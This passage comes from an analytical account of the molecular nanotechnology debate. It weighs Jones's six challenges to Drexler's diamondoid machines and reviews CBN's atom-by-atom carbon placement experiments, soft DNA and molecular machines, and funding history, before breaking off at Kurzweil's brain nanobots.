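Drexler later disputed Smalley's claim that enzymes work only in water. In a statement quoted in The Kurzweil Library's *Drexler vs. Smalley on molecular assembly*, he cited experiments by A. Klibanov at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which had shown since 1984 that many enzymes work in other liquids. The experiments refute Smalley's claim, but they don't help Drexler much. An enzyme in an organic solvent is still a flexible protein, and its ability to work there is no evidence that a rigid tool in a vacuum could build diamond.

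Smalley made his most durable objection in his last letter. He wrote that he had never seen a convincing argument that the list of reliable reactions and products was anything but "a very, very short list". Drexler had said that a designer could change the reactants or choose another product whenever a reaction went wrong, but this assumes the list is long enough to choose from. Neither man could settle this by argument, because the length of the list depends on how particular molecules behave.

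A few dependable reactions that build stiff carbon structures might be enough to make rods and gears, since most of the parts Drexler proposed consist largely of carbon. They would not be enough to make "almost anything", as popular accounts describe.

Freitas and Merkle correctly argue that a single workable design would prove feasibility, whereas a proof of impossibility would have to rule out every possible design. But no complete design existed to check. The manipulator arm in *Nanosystems* has about four million atoms, and Drexler did not specify what each atom was or how they were joined.

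### Surfaces that rearrange themselves

Jones took the debate beyond single reactions to whole machines. In *Six challenges for molecular nanotechnology*, on the blog Soft Machines, he complained that critics thought the flaws too obvious to explain, while defenders answered every criticism by saying that nobody had found an error in *Nanosystems*. He listed six weak points and suggested research to test each. Five concern the physics of the machines themselves, and the sixth is the route from present tools to the finished machines.

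Jones returned to some of these points in *IEEE Spectrum* in 2008. In *Research challenges for the diamondoid mechanosynthesis path to advanced nanotechnology*, Freitas and Merkle (2008) answered his article in nine brief points and called the difficulties "well-known research challenges, not showstoppers". Jones replied in February 2009 in *Nanobots, nanomedicine, Kurzweil, Freitas and Merkle*, also on Soft Machines, that what counts as a showstopper is a matter of opinion until the show has started.

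The first challenge is whether the parts would keep their shape. Every atom inside a crystal has neighbours on all sides. Atoms at the surface lack some of these neighbours and often shift into a new pattern as a result, which physicists call reconstruction. This affects a negligible share of the atoms in a large object, but a ball of diamond 1.4 nanometres across has only about 250 atoms, and roughly half of them lie at the surface.

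Designers of molecular gears and bearings had relied on software that treats a structure as stable if every atom has the right number of bonds and no bond is too distorted. Jones doubted that this test was good enough for parts with strained bonds and so much surface. Researchers had already found that some small diamond clusters are stable only with a coating of graphite-like carbon.

A part does not have to be in its most stable form to be useful. Diamond is slightly less stable than graphite at ordinary pressure, but it lasts because its atoms would have to cross a high energy barrier to rearrange. So a designer needs to know how high the barrier is and how much heat is available to push atoms over it.

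A rough calculation shows how strongly a part's lifetime depends on the energy barrier and the temperature. Suppose a vulnerable group of atoms vibrates ten trillion times a second, a typical rate, and each vibration could carry it over the barrier. If the barrier is 1 electronvolt, less than a third of the energy of a carbon–carbon bond, the part lasts a little under two hours at 27 °C and less than half a second at 127 °C. If the barrier is 1.5 electronvolts, the part lasts about 50,000 years at 27 °C and nine days at 127 °C.

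Freitas and Merkle replied that most nanodiamond crystals don't turn to graphite if they are properly passivated, meaning that other atoms, usually hydrogen, cap the loose bonds at the surface. Jones answered by citing quantum simulations that Raty and colleagues published in 2003. In those simulations, ideally capped diamond particles 1.2 and 1.4 nanometres across rearranged even at low temperature.

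Both could be right, because the outcome depends on size and shape. When a reader of the original post asked whether there was a maximum number of atoms, Jones said he expected the limits to apply to shapes that depart from simple compact clusters. Gear teeth and thin rods are such shapes. Another reader pointed out that a graphite coating might even be useful, since it would change a part's friction and reactivity. This challenge therefore seems likely to rule out some designs but not others. Researchers can test it one part at a time with quantum calculations.

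### Parts that never keep still

Heat keeps every part of a machine in random motion. Sealing the machine in a vacuum stops gas molecules from hitting it, but its own atoms keep vibrating. This motion is far too small to matter in a large machine, but in a nanoscale machine it can be as large as the parts that have to fit together.

The size of the movement depends on temperature and stiffness. If a part behaves like a spring, its typical (root-mean-square) displacement x is

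x = √(kT / K)

where k is Boltzmann's constant, T the absolute temperature and K the stiffness, which is the force needed to push the part a given distance. At 300 kelvin, or 27 °C, kT is about 4.1 × 10⁻²¹ joules. A part with a stiffness of 10 newtons per metre wanders about 0.02 nanometres, roughly a tenth of an atom's width. A part with a stiffness of 0.1 newtons per metre wanders about 0.2 nanometres, roughly the full width of an atom. The softer part couldn't reliably choose between one atomic site and the next.

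According to Jones, *Nanosystems* sets out the theory of thermal noise correctly but applies it to only one engineering design, the tip of a positioning arm, where the uncertainty in position is less than the diameter of an atom. He agreed that a working machine needs this precision but did not think it was sufficient. Even with an uncertainty that small, the tip could be badly off target too often. For illustration, suppose a reaction goes wrong whenever the tip strays more than 0.1 nanometres, half an atom's width, in either direction along one axis.

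| Stiffness (newtons per metre) | Typical displacement (nanometres) | Share of the time more than 0.1 nanometres off |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.014 | about 4 in a trillion |
| 10 | 0.020 | about 1 in a million |
| 5 | 0.029 | about 1 in 2,000 |
| 1 | 0.064 | about 1 in 8 |
| 0.1 | 0.20 | about 6 in 10 |

Even the tip with a stiffness of 10 may not be accurate enough. If one placement in a million failed, a machine of a billion atoms, the size Drexler once assumed for a replicator, would contain about a thousand misplaced atoms. Some of those errors would be harmless, and a factory could discard bad parts, but a thousand errors is still far from negligible.

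The arm also needs a mounting, and Jones noted that real mountings would wobble as much as the moving parts, whereas simulations of molecular machines hold the structure still at fixed points. When an arm of stiffness 10 stands on a mounting of stiffness 10, the combined stiffness is only 5, and the error rate rises about 600-fold. Gears and bearings also shake, and they have to mesh while shaking. So the calculation for a single tip can't show that a complex mechanism would work. Jones asked for simulations in which both the mechanism and its mounting move with heat.

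In the same table, doubling the stiffness from 10 to 20 cuts the error rate more than 200,000-fold, which helps the defenders' case. Cooling to 77 kelvin with liquid nitrogen also helps. It roughly halves the displacement, as would making everything four times stiffer. Jones wrote in *IEEE Spectrum*, in a passage quoted by the Foresight Institute, that devices limited to low temperatures and a vacuum would have almost no economic importance. That seems too strong for a factory, which could be kept cold and ship its products out, but it is a fair point about any nanobot that has to work inside a warm body.

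Freitas and Merkle replied that thermal noise is essential to biological molecular motors but not to diamondoid ones, which are built from stiff, diamond-like material. Jones agreed but saw this as a problem, because cells use the noise, whereas a rigid motor would get no benefit from it and would probably work worse. The two sides also disagreed over a comparison between a nanobot in the body and a rubber clock in a clothes dryer. Freitas and Merkle objected that a nanobot moves through thick fluid, while the clock moves through air. They were right about that, but being surrounded by fluid does not make a nanobot's parts stiffer.

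### Friction and heat

Small machines have a lot of surface area for their volume, which makes friction and sticking a bigger problem. Jones pointed to MEMS (micro-electromechanical systems), silicon devices whose parts measure thousandths of a millimetre. As engineers try to shrink them further, many fail because the parts seize up.

Proponents expected molecular machines to escape this because their surfaces would be atomically perfect. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* gives the case in some detail. Feynman suggested in 1959 that tiny bearings should run dry. Drexler worked out in 1987 how a bearing's symmetry could keep its friction low, and Merkle later concluded that parts with very low static friction (the resistance to starting to slide) should be feasible. In simulations by groups at NASA and the California Institute of Technology, molecular gears and pumps ran well even above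 their design speeds. In one experiment, Cumings and Zettl slid one carbon nanotube inside another with almost no friction.

In their 2008 letter, Freitas and Merkle also cited superlubricity, which experimenters had observed. If the atoms of two surfaces line up, each surface settles into the hollows of the other, like two egg boxes, and sliding them takes force. If the atomic spacings don't match, the forces on different atoms largely cancel out and the surfaces slide easily.

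Jones accepted that superlubricity was real, though he thought the remaining friction was probably not zero. He questioned whether it would carry over to moving machines. Diamond slides well in bulk because it is very stiff, but a small diamond part at room temperature is, in his words, "rather floppy". When a moving part stretches chemical bonds so far that they stop behaving as perfect springs, energy passes from the useful motion into random vibration, which is heat. This can happen even when static friction is low. Jones also wrote that where others had simulated sliding directly, as Harrison and colleagues did for diamond surfaces in 1992, the estimates in *Nanosystems* turned out much too low.

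More friction would hurt some designs more than others. In Drexler's rod-logic computer, the gates account for about 13 of the 60 nanowatts of heat. If the gates lost ten times as much energy as he calculated, the total would roughly triple, and a cubic centimetre packed with these computers would have to shed nearly three megawatts of heat. But the computers could run more slowly. If drag rises in proportion to speed, as it does for slow motion through a fluid, halving the speed cuts the heating to a quarter.

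For this reason, friction seems to limit how fast the machines could run rather than prevent them from working. Drexler and his colleagues recognised such a limit in their 2001 rebuttal. They pointed out that Smalley had assumed a billion atom placements a second, a thousand times the rate in *Nanosystems*, and that a diamondoid machine working at this rate would overheat and fall apart within milliseconds. But the scenarios of runaway growth depend on speed, and heat also shortens the life of parts that are only just stable. The part with a 1.5-electronvolt barrier lost nearly all of its 50,000-year lifetime when it warmed by 100 degrees.

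### A motor nobody has designed in full

Supporters claim that molecular machines could deliver enormous power for their size. According to Jones, their confidence rests on one electrostatic motor described in *Nanosystems*, which works like a Van de Graaff generator in reverse. The generator uses a moving belt to carry electric charge to a metal dome, while the motor uses a supply of charge to turn its moving part.

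Jones thought the concept very ingenious but found only a broad outline of a design. The motor picks up charge through successive contacts between materials that hold their electrons with different strengths, but Drexler did not say which materials. Metals would be a natural choice, but their surfaces are especially likely to rearrange. Metal surfaces that touch at this scale also stick together, so the contacts have to stay slightly apart and electrons have to cross the gap by quantum tunnelling.

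A tunnelling current typically changes about tenfold for every 0.1 nanometre change in the width of the gap. A wobble of 0.02 nanometres would change the current by more than half, and one of 0.2 nanometres would change it a hundredfold. The motor therefore depends on the stiffness of its mounting, just as the positioning arm does.

Freitas and Merkle's letter contains no fuller design of the motor. A reader of Jones's post suggested replacing rotation with a lever that electric forces flip between two positions, which might be easier. Cells have rotary motors, so physics allows a motor of this size. But the claimed power figures, and any growth rates that depend on them, are for a machine whose materials nobody has chosen.

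### A sealed interior with a door

Drexler's machines would work inside what he calls a eutactic environment, a space in which every molecule is where the designer put it. Stray molecules would stick to exposed surfaces and react there as the parts pressed on them, causing permanent damage. But the machine has to take in raw materials, and a factory also has to deliver its products. Jones calls this the feed-through problem, after the fittings that carry things through the wall of a laboratory vacuum chamber. He says these fittings cause all the trouble in vacuum experiments.

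*Nanosystems* includes a "molecular mill" that would pick out the right molecules and pass them inside, but Jones considered it a rough sketch. Proponents cite the pumps in cell membranes as evidence that such sorting is possible, but these pumps are flexible and make mistakes. A calcium pump selects calcium over sodium fairly well, and the cell can tolerate its errors. A eutactic machine has to exclude water and oxygen almost perfectly, even in the body, where water is everywhere.

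Suppose an inlet admits a million molecules a second, enough to supply an arm that places one molecule at a time at the rate Drexler assumed. If one in a million is the wrong kind, a contaminant enters every second. A reader of Jones's post proposed a "six sigma" standard, which in industry means about 3.4 faults per million and would let in three or four contaminants a second. Sorting stages in series would do much better. Two independent stages, each with an error rate of one in a million, would admit one contaminant about every twelve days, and a third would reduce that to one about every 30,000 years. The inlet therefore needn't be perfect, but somebody still has to design a rigid stage with an error rate as low as one in a million.

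Freitas and Merkle answered that a nanorobot's gears would sit in sealed housings, and that most products are made in one environment and used in another. Jones granted the second point, since computer chips come from ultra-clean factories and work well in a scruffy office. But a chip is completely sealed and exchanges only electrical signals with the outside. A nanobot has to exchange molecules, so its housing can't stay shut.

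This is a much bigger obstacle for nanobots than for nanofactories. A factory could take in chemicals purified by an ordinary plant and pass its products out through a series of airlocks. A nanobot feeding on blood or soil has neither advantage. Drexler's move to fixed factories therefore made his proposal more physically plausible.

In his 2009 reply, Jones wrote, "None of my objections amounts to a proof of physical impossibility," and added that what physical law permits is not necessarily likely. *IEEE Spectrum* had claimed on its contents page that nanobots "violate the laws of physics", but Jones never said so, as the Foresight Institute pointed out in his defence. In the comments under his list of challenges, he said that if he were refereeing a $50 million proposal to develop molecular nanotechnology, he would reject it but offer $2 million for preliminary studies and invite the applicants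 back in two years.

### What living cells prove

Jones thinks Drexler's most compelling argument comes from cell biology. Cells contain motors that turn chemical energy into motion very efficiently, pumps that control what crosses a membrane, and ribosomes that build proteins to order. Evolution produced these from soft materials without a designer, so Drexler argues that engineers who can plan ahead and build with diamond should be able to do better.

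The first half of the argument, that physics allows molecular machines, is sound. Jones (2009), in *Challenges in Soft Nanotechnology*, calls cells "compelling existence proofs" that sophisticated nanoscale devices are possible. Bacteria copy themselves, so self-replicating molecular machines are possible too. Thermal noise and quantum uncertainty therefore don't rule out molecular machines in general.

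In Physics World's *The future of nanotechnology*, Jones explains that cells work because of the conditions that make rigid machinery difficult. Random motion carries molecules to where they are needed, and strong surface forces pull parts together into the right structures. Cells' motors work by changing shape, so they must be flexible. A stiff, dry machine made of diamond would have to suppress the random motion and prevent the sticking. The success of cells is no evidence that it could do this, let alone outperform cells. Jones concludes that rigid machines break no physical law but are the approach least likely to deliver results, and that engineers should use soft materials and biological principles instead.

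The same gap appears in Merkle's reply to the chemist Martin Moskovits, in *Nanotechnology debate round 1 to Merkle over Moskovits*. Moskovits had called mechanosynthesis inefficient and doubted that it could build large objects in a reasonable time. Merkle answered that ribosomes must be efficient, since they evidently build large structures from molecular parts. Ribosomes are efficient, but they work with proteins in warm water, so their efficiency doesn't necessarily carry over to a different kind of machine.

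Freitas and Merkle have a better answer in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*. They note that cells contain recognisable struts, bearings and motors, and that diamond-like materials would be stronger and stiffer than protein and would vibrate less. They also compare assemblers with aircraft, since engineers built the Boeing 747 even though evolution never did. The comparison is reasonable up to a point, but birds did not prove that jets would work. Engineers had to establish that separately by testing wings and engines. Aircraft also outperform birds only in some respects, such as speed and load, and they cannot feed themselves or reproduce.

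In one respect, Jones concludes more from biology than the evidence supports. He argues that billions of years of evolution have adapted life so well to nanoscale physics that he would be very surprised if people could do better. This argument has some force against grey goo, which would have to compete with bacteria in the environments they are adapted to, but much less against a nanofactory. No organism has ever had purified feedstock, outside power and a sealed vacuum to work in, so evolution has not tested machines that depend on them. The absence of diamond gears in nature is therefore weak evidence that they would fail in a factory.

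### The National Research Council's review

The nearest thing to an official verdict is the National Research Council's *A Matter of Size* (2006), a review of the US government's nanotechnology programme. The committee had to judge whether molecular self-assembly, in which parts come together by themselves, was feasible for manufacturing. After a workshop of experts in February 2005, it decided to also consider, more broadly, systems that build complex products with molecular precision.

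The committee found self-assembly feasible for making materials and simple devices, which industry was already doing. It saw a problem with very complex products, because simple self-assembly cannot correct mistakes. If one joint in 10,000 goes wrong, about 90 per cent of products with 1,000 joints would be perfect, but only about one in 22,000 products with 100,000 joints would be. Manufacturers overcome this by restricting how parts can move and by removing bad parts between stages. Drexler proposes restricting how parts move, so this reasoning gives him some support.

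The committee also saw no fundamental physical barrier to patterning surfaces at atomic dimensions, and estimated that industry would reach that scale in about 40 years if the smallest features kept halving in size every five years. To make large objects cheaply, however, molecular machines would need to combine very low error rates, very high speed and near-perfect energy efficiency. The committee acknowledged that proponents had published technical arguments for the feasibility of such performance.

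The National Academies committee did not find the theoretical arguments for molecular manufacturing sufficient. In passages quoted in the Foresight Institute's *National Academies nanotechnology report calls for experimentation toward molecular manufacturing*, the committee called the theoretical work "visionary engineering analysis" and wrote that no verifiable experiments appeared to exist to support predictions of reliability. It recommended experiments that could test the abstract models.

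The Foresight Institute presented this in its headline as a call for experiments, but sceptics could just as fairly call it a refusal to endorse the calculations. The committee neither confirmed Smalley's claim of impossibility nor accepted Drexler's performance figures. No review of similar standing seems to have replaced the committee's in the twenty years since. Computing is now far cheaper, so the quantum calculations and simulations that include heat, which Jones asked for, would cost much less than the $2 million he was prepared to offer.

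## What have experiments achieved so far?

The National Research Council asked for experiments in 2006, and a few groups have since done some. They have put carbon atoms where they wanted them and joined them together, but only a few atoms at a time, on silicon and in extreme cold. Nobody has yet built a diamondoid gear or bearing this way, let alone a nanobot.

### From pushing atoms to bonding them

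Don Eigler, a physicist at IBM, was the first to arrange single atoms in a planned pattern. He used a scanning tunnelling microscope, which holds a sharp metal tip about a nanometre above a surface and measures the tiny electric current that flows across the gap. The current changes as the tip passes over each atom, and the microscope uses these changes to produce an image. The tip can also drag atoms across the surface. In 1990 Eigler and his colleague Erhard Schweizer published a picture of 35 xenon atoms on nickel that spelled "IBM".

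Xenon hardly bonds to anything, so those atoms stayed put only because the apparatus was a few degrees above absolute zero. A machine part needs covalent bonds, which are strong bonds formed when atoms share electrons. Mechanosynthesis means making such bonds by pressing or pulling molecules into place, and each step is harder than pushing xenon. The operator has to find one site on the workpiece to within a fraction of an atom's width and bring a reactive molecule to it, pointing the right way. The tool's cargo then has to bond to the workpiece and come off the tool. Finally, the operator has to check what happened, which turned out to be the obstacle in work on diamond.

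Engineers already have an established technique for placing certain atoms precisely on silicon. They coat the silicon with hydrogen, knock off chosen hydrogen atoms with electrons from the tip of a scanning tunneling microscope, and let in a gas whose molecules stick only to the bare spots. *Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication* (Barrera, Thanabalasingam and colleagues, 2025) lists single-atom transistors and quantum gates among the results. But the gas molecules land at random angles, and researchers have achieved atomically precise placement with only a few elements, including phosphorus and arsenic. The method suits electronics because it writes a pattern on a surface, but it does not build upwards.

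Other groups have moved bonded atoms using mechanical force alone. In 2008 Yoshiaki Sugimoto and colleagues in Japan used an atomic force microscope, which senses force instead of current, to swap tin and silicon atoms between tip and surface at room temperature. This showed mechanical control of strong bonds, but the swaps only replaced atoms in an existing layer and did not add any to it.

### The Nanofactory Collaboration

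Freitas and Merkle, who began working together informally in 2000, wanted to start directly with diamond. By 2010 their Nanofactory Collaboration had 25 participants at 13 institutions in four countries, who each found their own funding. They planned four stages: making diamond by mechanosynthesis, assembling the parts under computer control, running millions of assembly lines in parallel, and building a nanofactory. They scheduled the first three to be finished by 2023 and commercial nanofactories to be on sale by 2030. As of October 2026, the first stage is incomplete.

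Most of the work was calculation. The best-known design was a tool for placing two carbon atoms on diamond. It had three fused carbon cages and two germanium or silicon atoms that held the carbon pair at the tip. Mann and colleagues simulated it in 2004 and found that the pair bonds easily to the diamond, releasing about 3 electronvolts. Pulling the tool away and leaving the pair behind takes about 5 electronvolts, which a mechanical arm could supply, but pulling the pair back off the diamond takes less. In the simulations, the germanium tool failed to leave the pair behind four times out of five, and the silicon tool failed every time. Two such tools would also fuse if they met tip to tip, or one would strip hydrogen from the other.

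In a 2006 follow-up paper from the same programme, the simulated germanium tool placed its cargo reliably at both room temperature and 80 kelvin, and the silicon tool worked at the lower temperature. This reversal may be correct, since the bond that breaks first depends on how the tool pulls as well as on the final energies. But two simulations of one tool had given nearly opposite results, and only an experiment could show which was right. By 2007 Freitas and Merkle had a full set of 65 reaction sequences and nine tools, enough in theory to make diamond, graphene and the tools themselves. This directly addressed Smalley's complaint that the list of reliable reactions would be very short, but it was also purely theoretical work.

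Philip Moriarty, a physicist at the University of Nottingham, agreed to try the experiments, although in 2004 he had called even the most basic reaction in the scheme nearly impossible in practice, partly because he saw no way for one tool to locate another. He also knew from his own work that molecules often stuck permanently to the tip instead of sliding across the surface. His project started in October 2008 with about $3 million for five years.

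After ten months on diamond, Moriarty's group had only a few poorly resolved images. Without clear images, they could not have told a successful placement from a failed one. A microscope tip often loses its atomic sharpness during use. On silicon, they could restore it with a voltage pulse or by pressing it gently into the surface. Diamond is too hard for that, so each time they had to move the tip to a metal sample, repair it there and bring it back. Good diamond surfaces are also difficult to prepare, whereas passing a current through silicon heats it to about 1,200 °C and leaves wide, flat terraces.

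He switched to silicon after about a year and had much more success with it. His group flipped pairs of surface atoms back and forth by pushing on them. This produced a working mechanical switch but placed no new atoms. The Collaboration's tool for diamond remained untested.

### Carbon on silicon

The work resumed in Ottawa at CBN Nano Technologies, a sister company of the Canadian Bank Note Company, which prints currency and passports. According to a scientist's biography in *Frontiers of Longevity Science*, CBN Nano Technologies grew out of Nanofactory Corporation, which the banknote company bought in 2017. Freitas and Merkle co-authored its main papers.

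CBN's researchers avoided the problem of the unreliable tip by swapping the roles of tip and surface. As Barrera and colleagues explain, their moving probe ends in a flat silicon crystal tens of nanometres across, which is the workpiece. The tools are molecules that stand on a second silicon surface facing it. Each has three legs, a rigid cage for a body, and a head of two carbon atoms with an iodine cap. The molecules are tall and narrow enough to also work as microscope tips, so they can image the workpiece. If the workpiece gets dirty, heating cleans it, and this can be repeated at least a dozen times.

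To remove a hydrogen atom, the operator first uses a voltage to strip off the iodine cap, exposing a very reactive carbon end, then lines up that end with the target. The operator then sets the voltage to zero so that only movement drives the reaction. The two surfaces repeatedly come together and draw apart, getting 50 picometres (roughly a quarter of an atom's width) closer each time. At first, an energy barrier of about 1.2 electronvolts holds the hydrogen in place. As the gap closes, the barrier shrinks to nothing and the hydrogen jumps to the carbon. The operator then images the site with a fresh molecule to check the result.

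Placing carbon is harder because the tool has to release it. Cowie, Deimert and colleagues (2026), in *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*, first removed two hydrogen atoms to create a reactive site, then touched it with an uncapped tool and pulled back. As the tool retracts, the carbon breaks its bond with either the tool's germanium atom or the workpiece. This is a small example of Smalley's "sticky fingers" problem. The calculated strengths were 5.20 electronvolts for the bond to the tool and 5.14 for the bond to the workpiece, which slightly favours the carbon staying on the tool. Yet the carbon went to the workpiece in 93 per cent of attempts.

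The same tool was much less dependable on bare silicon, without the hydrogen coating. Blue, Morin and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication*, found that it often pulled a silicon atom out of the surface instead of leaving its carbon behind. They then made a second tool to remove silicon atoms deliberately. They shortened the legs and replaced the germanium atom with carbon, which strengthened the bond that had been breaking. The new tool removed a silicon atom every time.

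| Operation | Successes | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Remove a chosen hydrogen atom | 27 of 28 | 96% |
| Place a carbon pair on a prepared site | 184 of 197 | 93% |
| Place a second pair beside it | 71 of 73 | 97% |
| Extend one pair to a chain of four atoms | 45 of 49 | 92% |
| Extend the neighbouring pair as well | 27 of 32 | 84% |
| Place a carbon pair on bare silicon | 107 of 197 | 54% |
| Remove a silicon atom with the redesigned tool | 163 of 163 | 100% |

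The largest carbon pattern was an X of 18 atoms in nine separate pairs, and the longest continuous chain had four atoms. Structures like these stayed intact for days at least. With the redesigned tool, the team also removed about ten silicon atoms to form an L. When one operation left a stray atom on the surface, they removed it.

### How far this is from a machine part

These results weaken one of the main objections from the previous section. *Mechanosynthesis*, an article on a website about cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of later revival), argues that fat and sticky fingers have turned out to be design problems rather than prohibitions in these limited systems, which seems right. The biography of the CBN scientist overstates the 2026 results by presenting them as settling the question of feasibility. So far, experiments have added about four reactions to Smalley's list of reliable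 ones: taking hydrogen from silicon, taking silicon from silicon, putting carbon pairs on silicon, and adding carbon pairs to carbon pairs.

The success rates are impressive for chemistry but poor for manufacturing. Multiplying the four carbon rates in the table gives about a 70 per cent chance of making two adjacent four-atom chains without a mistake. If a structure needed a hundred placements, each with a 93 per cent chance of success, about one attempt in a thousand would produce it correctly. The silicon-removing tool succeeded 100 times in a row, but its true failure rate could still be up to about 3 per cent. Inspection and repair can correct many of these errors, but they take time.

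If a microscope placed one carbon pair a minute, a generous assumption when every step includes several scans, it would need almost four years of continuous work to build the four-million-atom arm from *Nanosystems*. The job would also use up two million tool molecules, because each delivers its cargo only once and nobody has yet shown how to reload one. Automation could speed up the work, but the microscope would still work on one site at a time. AZoNano's *Scientists Train AI to Build Custom Quantum Materials Atom by Atom* (2026) describes an AI system at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States that manipulates single molecules.

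CBN placed its carbon at 4 kelvin. By the formula for thermal motion in the previous section, a part at that temperature wanders about a ninth as far as it would at room temperature. Silicon removal also worked at 77 kelvin, the temperature of liquid nitrogen, which is encouraging for a refrigerated factory. But these experiments don't test whether a tool could work in a warm body.

Almost all this evidence comes from one company, CBN. The papers are preprints, their authors declare a financial interest, and CBN keeps the data behind the silicon-removal paper private as intellectual property. Cowie and colleagues do cite an earlier experiment by a different group, Bothra and colleagues (2023), who used a carbon radical on a surface to transfer single gold atoms. Confidence in the carbon placements would increase more if a second laboratory repeated them than if CBN built another structure.

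### Two proposed routes to diamond machines

Jones's sixth challenge was that even a perfect placement tool would be a long way from a nanofactory. On Soft Machines, he pointed out that proponents disagreed about the route. Freitas wanted to improve scanning probes until they could do mechanosynthesis directly. Drexler preferred to start with soft nanotechnology, meaning devices that work as cell machinery does, and to use proteins and other biological materials to build progressively stiffer machines, eventually ones made of diamond.

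Jones thought the direct route was interesting science but formidably difficult in practice, and experiments since then have proved him right on both points. He was harsher about Drexler's route, which would at some stage require a wet, floppy device to build a dry, rigid one. Jones wrote that he didn't see how this could happen, and that nobody could judge whether it was feasible without a concrete proposal.

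The Nanofactory Collaboration considered the soft route roundabout and avoided it because it expected that factories made of DNA or protein could not build anything close to diamondoid in strength or stiffness. But its direct route also lacked a detailed plan for a long time. By the Collaboration's own account, the first comprehensive description of an experimental path to a nanofactory did not appear until 2025, though it had once set 2030 as the date for commercial sales.

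Jones also wrote in the comments under his post that a 15-year timeline for molecular nanotechnology was not credible. He was right, since more than 15 years have passed and it has not been achieved.

### What soft machines can do now

Chemists and biologists have built many small devices that move, carry things or join molecules. In 1999, Ben Feringa's group in the Netherlands made a molecule that turns in one direction when light shines on it, and he shared the 2016 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for this work. In 2013, David Leigh's group in Manchester made a device closer to an assembler. It is a molecular ring that travels along a thread, picks up three amino acids in order and links them together. Each link takes hours to form, while a bacterial ribosome adds up to about 20 amino acids a second. The ring also removes the amino acids from the thread as it moves, so the device works only once.

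DNA has proved a better building material for complicated shapes, because a designer can choose which strands will stick to which. In 2017, Lulu Qian's group at the California Institute of Technology reported a DNA robot that wanders randomly over a DNA surface, picks up two kinds of molecule and drops each kind at its own destination. *Toward three-dimensional DNA industrial nanorobots* (Feng Zhou and colleagues, 2023) is more relevant to the scenarios here. It describes a device about 100 nanometres across that grips DNA parts, aligns them so that ultraviolet light can weld them, releases the product and returns to its starting position. The device can also produce copies of itself.

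This artificial nanoscale robot replicates itself, which popular accounts often treat as the major missing step, but it is still far from grey goo. It can copy itself only where researchers supply ready-made DNA strands and control each cycle by changing the temperature and switching on the light. Its ability to fold DNA also gives it no way to make diamond.

AI has helped protein designers advance quickly. David Baker of the University of Washington shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for computational protein design. His group has since used AI to design enzymes that cut particular chemical bonds, but living cells still have to make these proteins.

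In 2025, researchers at the universities of Pennsylvania and Michigan reported one of the larger devices, a robot with its own computer, sensors and solar cells. It swims by using an electric field to push on ions in the surrounding liquid, and can measure temperature to within about a third of a degree. It is barely visible to the naked eye, but it has about three million times the volume of a nanobot one micrometre across and would not fit through most of the body's blood vessels.

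| Device | Size | Power source | What it can do | Can it build or copy? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feringa's motor | 1 to 2 nanometres | Light | Turns in one direction | No |
| Leigh's ring and thread | A few nanometres | Chemical reactions | Links three amino acids in order | Builds one short chain, once |
| AI-designed enzyme | A few nanometres | The reacting molecules | Cuts particular bonds | No |
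| Qian's DNA robot | About 20 nanometres | Random motion and DNA binding | Sorts two kinds of molecule | No |
| Zhou's DNA robot | About 100 nanometres | Heat cycles and ultraviolet light | Grips, aligns and joins DNA parts | Both, from supplied DNA and under outside control |
| CBN's molecular tool | About 1 nanometre, inside a laboratory microscope | The microscope's motors | Adds or removes one or two atoms | Builds chains of up to four carbon atoms; no copying |
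| Pennsylvania and Michigan robot | About 200 × 300 × 50 micrometres | Light | Swims, senses, follows a program | No |
| Gut bacterium, for comparison | About 2 micrometres | Food | Swims, senses, feeds | Both, unaided |

No artificial device in the table combines the abilities that a nanobot would need. The only robot with a computer can't build anything, and the devices that can build depend on equipment vastly larger than themselves. Only the bacterium has all these abilities, in a body a couple of micrometres long.

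The greatest practical success of soft nanotechnology so far is the messenger RNA vaccines against COVID-19, of which people have received billions of doses. They carry their RNA in lipid (fatty) particles about 100 nanometres across. These particles are not machines, and they assemble by themselves when manufacturers mix the lipids and RNA in liquid. A cell takes the particle into a small acidic compartment, where the acid gives some of the lipids a positive charge. This helps them break through the compartment's wall and release the RNA, which the cell's ribosomes then use to build the vaccine protein.

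Each particle relies on the random motion and stickiness that diamondoid designers hope to suppress, so the vaccines are good evidence for Jones's view that an approach using these effects would produce results first. They are weaker evidence against diamondoid machines, because delivering a drug is much easier than building a factory.

### Was a lack of money to blame?

Proponents reply that the comparison is unfair because nobody funded their programme. The figures partly support them. The Nanofactory Collaboration estimated that its members donated time and equipment worth about $200,000 a year from 2001 to 2007 and about $800,000 a year from 2008 to 2010. It said it needed $1 million to $5 million a year. Drug companies and governments have spent far more on lipid particles.

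Jones answered this complaint on his blog. He wrote that a few million dollars is little money by the standards of American or British science, and that he saw no political conspiracy to withhold it. In his view, very few scientists applied for such grants because very few thought the idea had "the remotest chance of working". Jones was then advising Britain's Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council on its nanotechnology programme, and the council later paid for Moriarty's experiments. Moriarty's attempt on diamond stalled because of problems with the tip and the surface, and there is no sign that he ran out of money.

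But the reply is out of date. In 2019 the federal government put C$40 million into CBN's nanotechnology project, which had a total budget of C$220 million according to the Government of Canada's *Minister Bains announces investment that will position Canada as global leader* (2019). BetaKit reported that the banknote company was to provide the other C$180 million. At the 2019 exchange rate, the total would have paid for more than thirty years of the Collaboration's work at the highest rate of funding it had requested. CBN may not have spent it all, and some of it probably went on equipment and commercial development.

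The money evidently helped CBN's researchers achieve what a loose network of volunteers could not. They had custom-built microscopes, chemists to design new tool molecules and dozens of staff. Their progress also gives some idea of how hard the problem is even with plentiful funding. Henderson (2019), in *Canadian Bank Note Company poised for further diversification*, described the project as a five-year effort to commercialise atomically precise manufacturing. Seven years later, the project's longest published carbon chain is four atoms long.

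## Could nanobots link living brains to computers?

Kurzweil's nanobots would also have to work inside a living brain. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he described billions of them in the brain's capillaries, its finest blood vessels, exchanging signals with nearby neurons. They could create a virtual reality from within the nervous system, and they would add machine intelligence to the person's own. His article in the magazine issue that Tucker introduced explains how this might change the brain's wiring. Because the nanobots would communicate with one another, a signal detected beside one neuron could trigger a distant one, effectively creating a new connection. They could also break a connection by stopping a neuron from firing.

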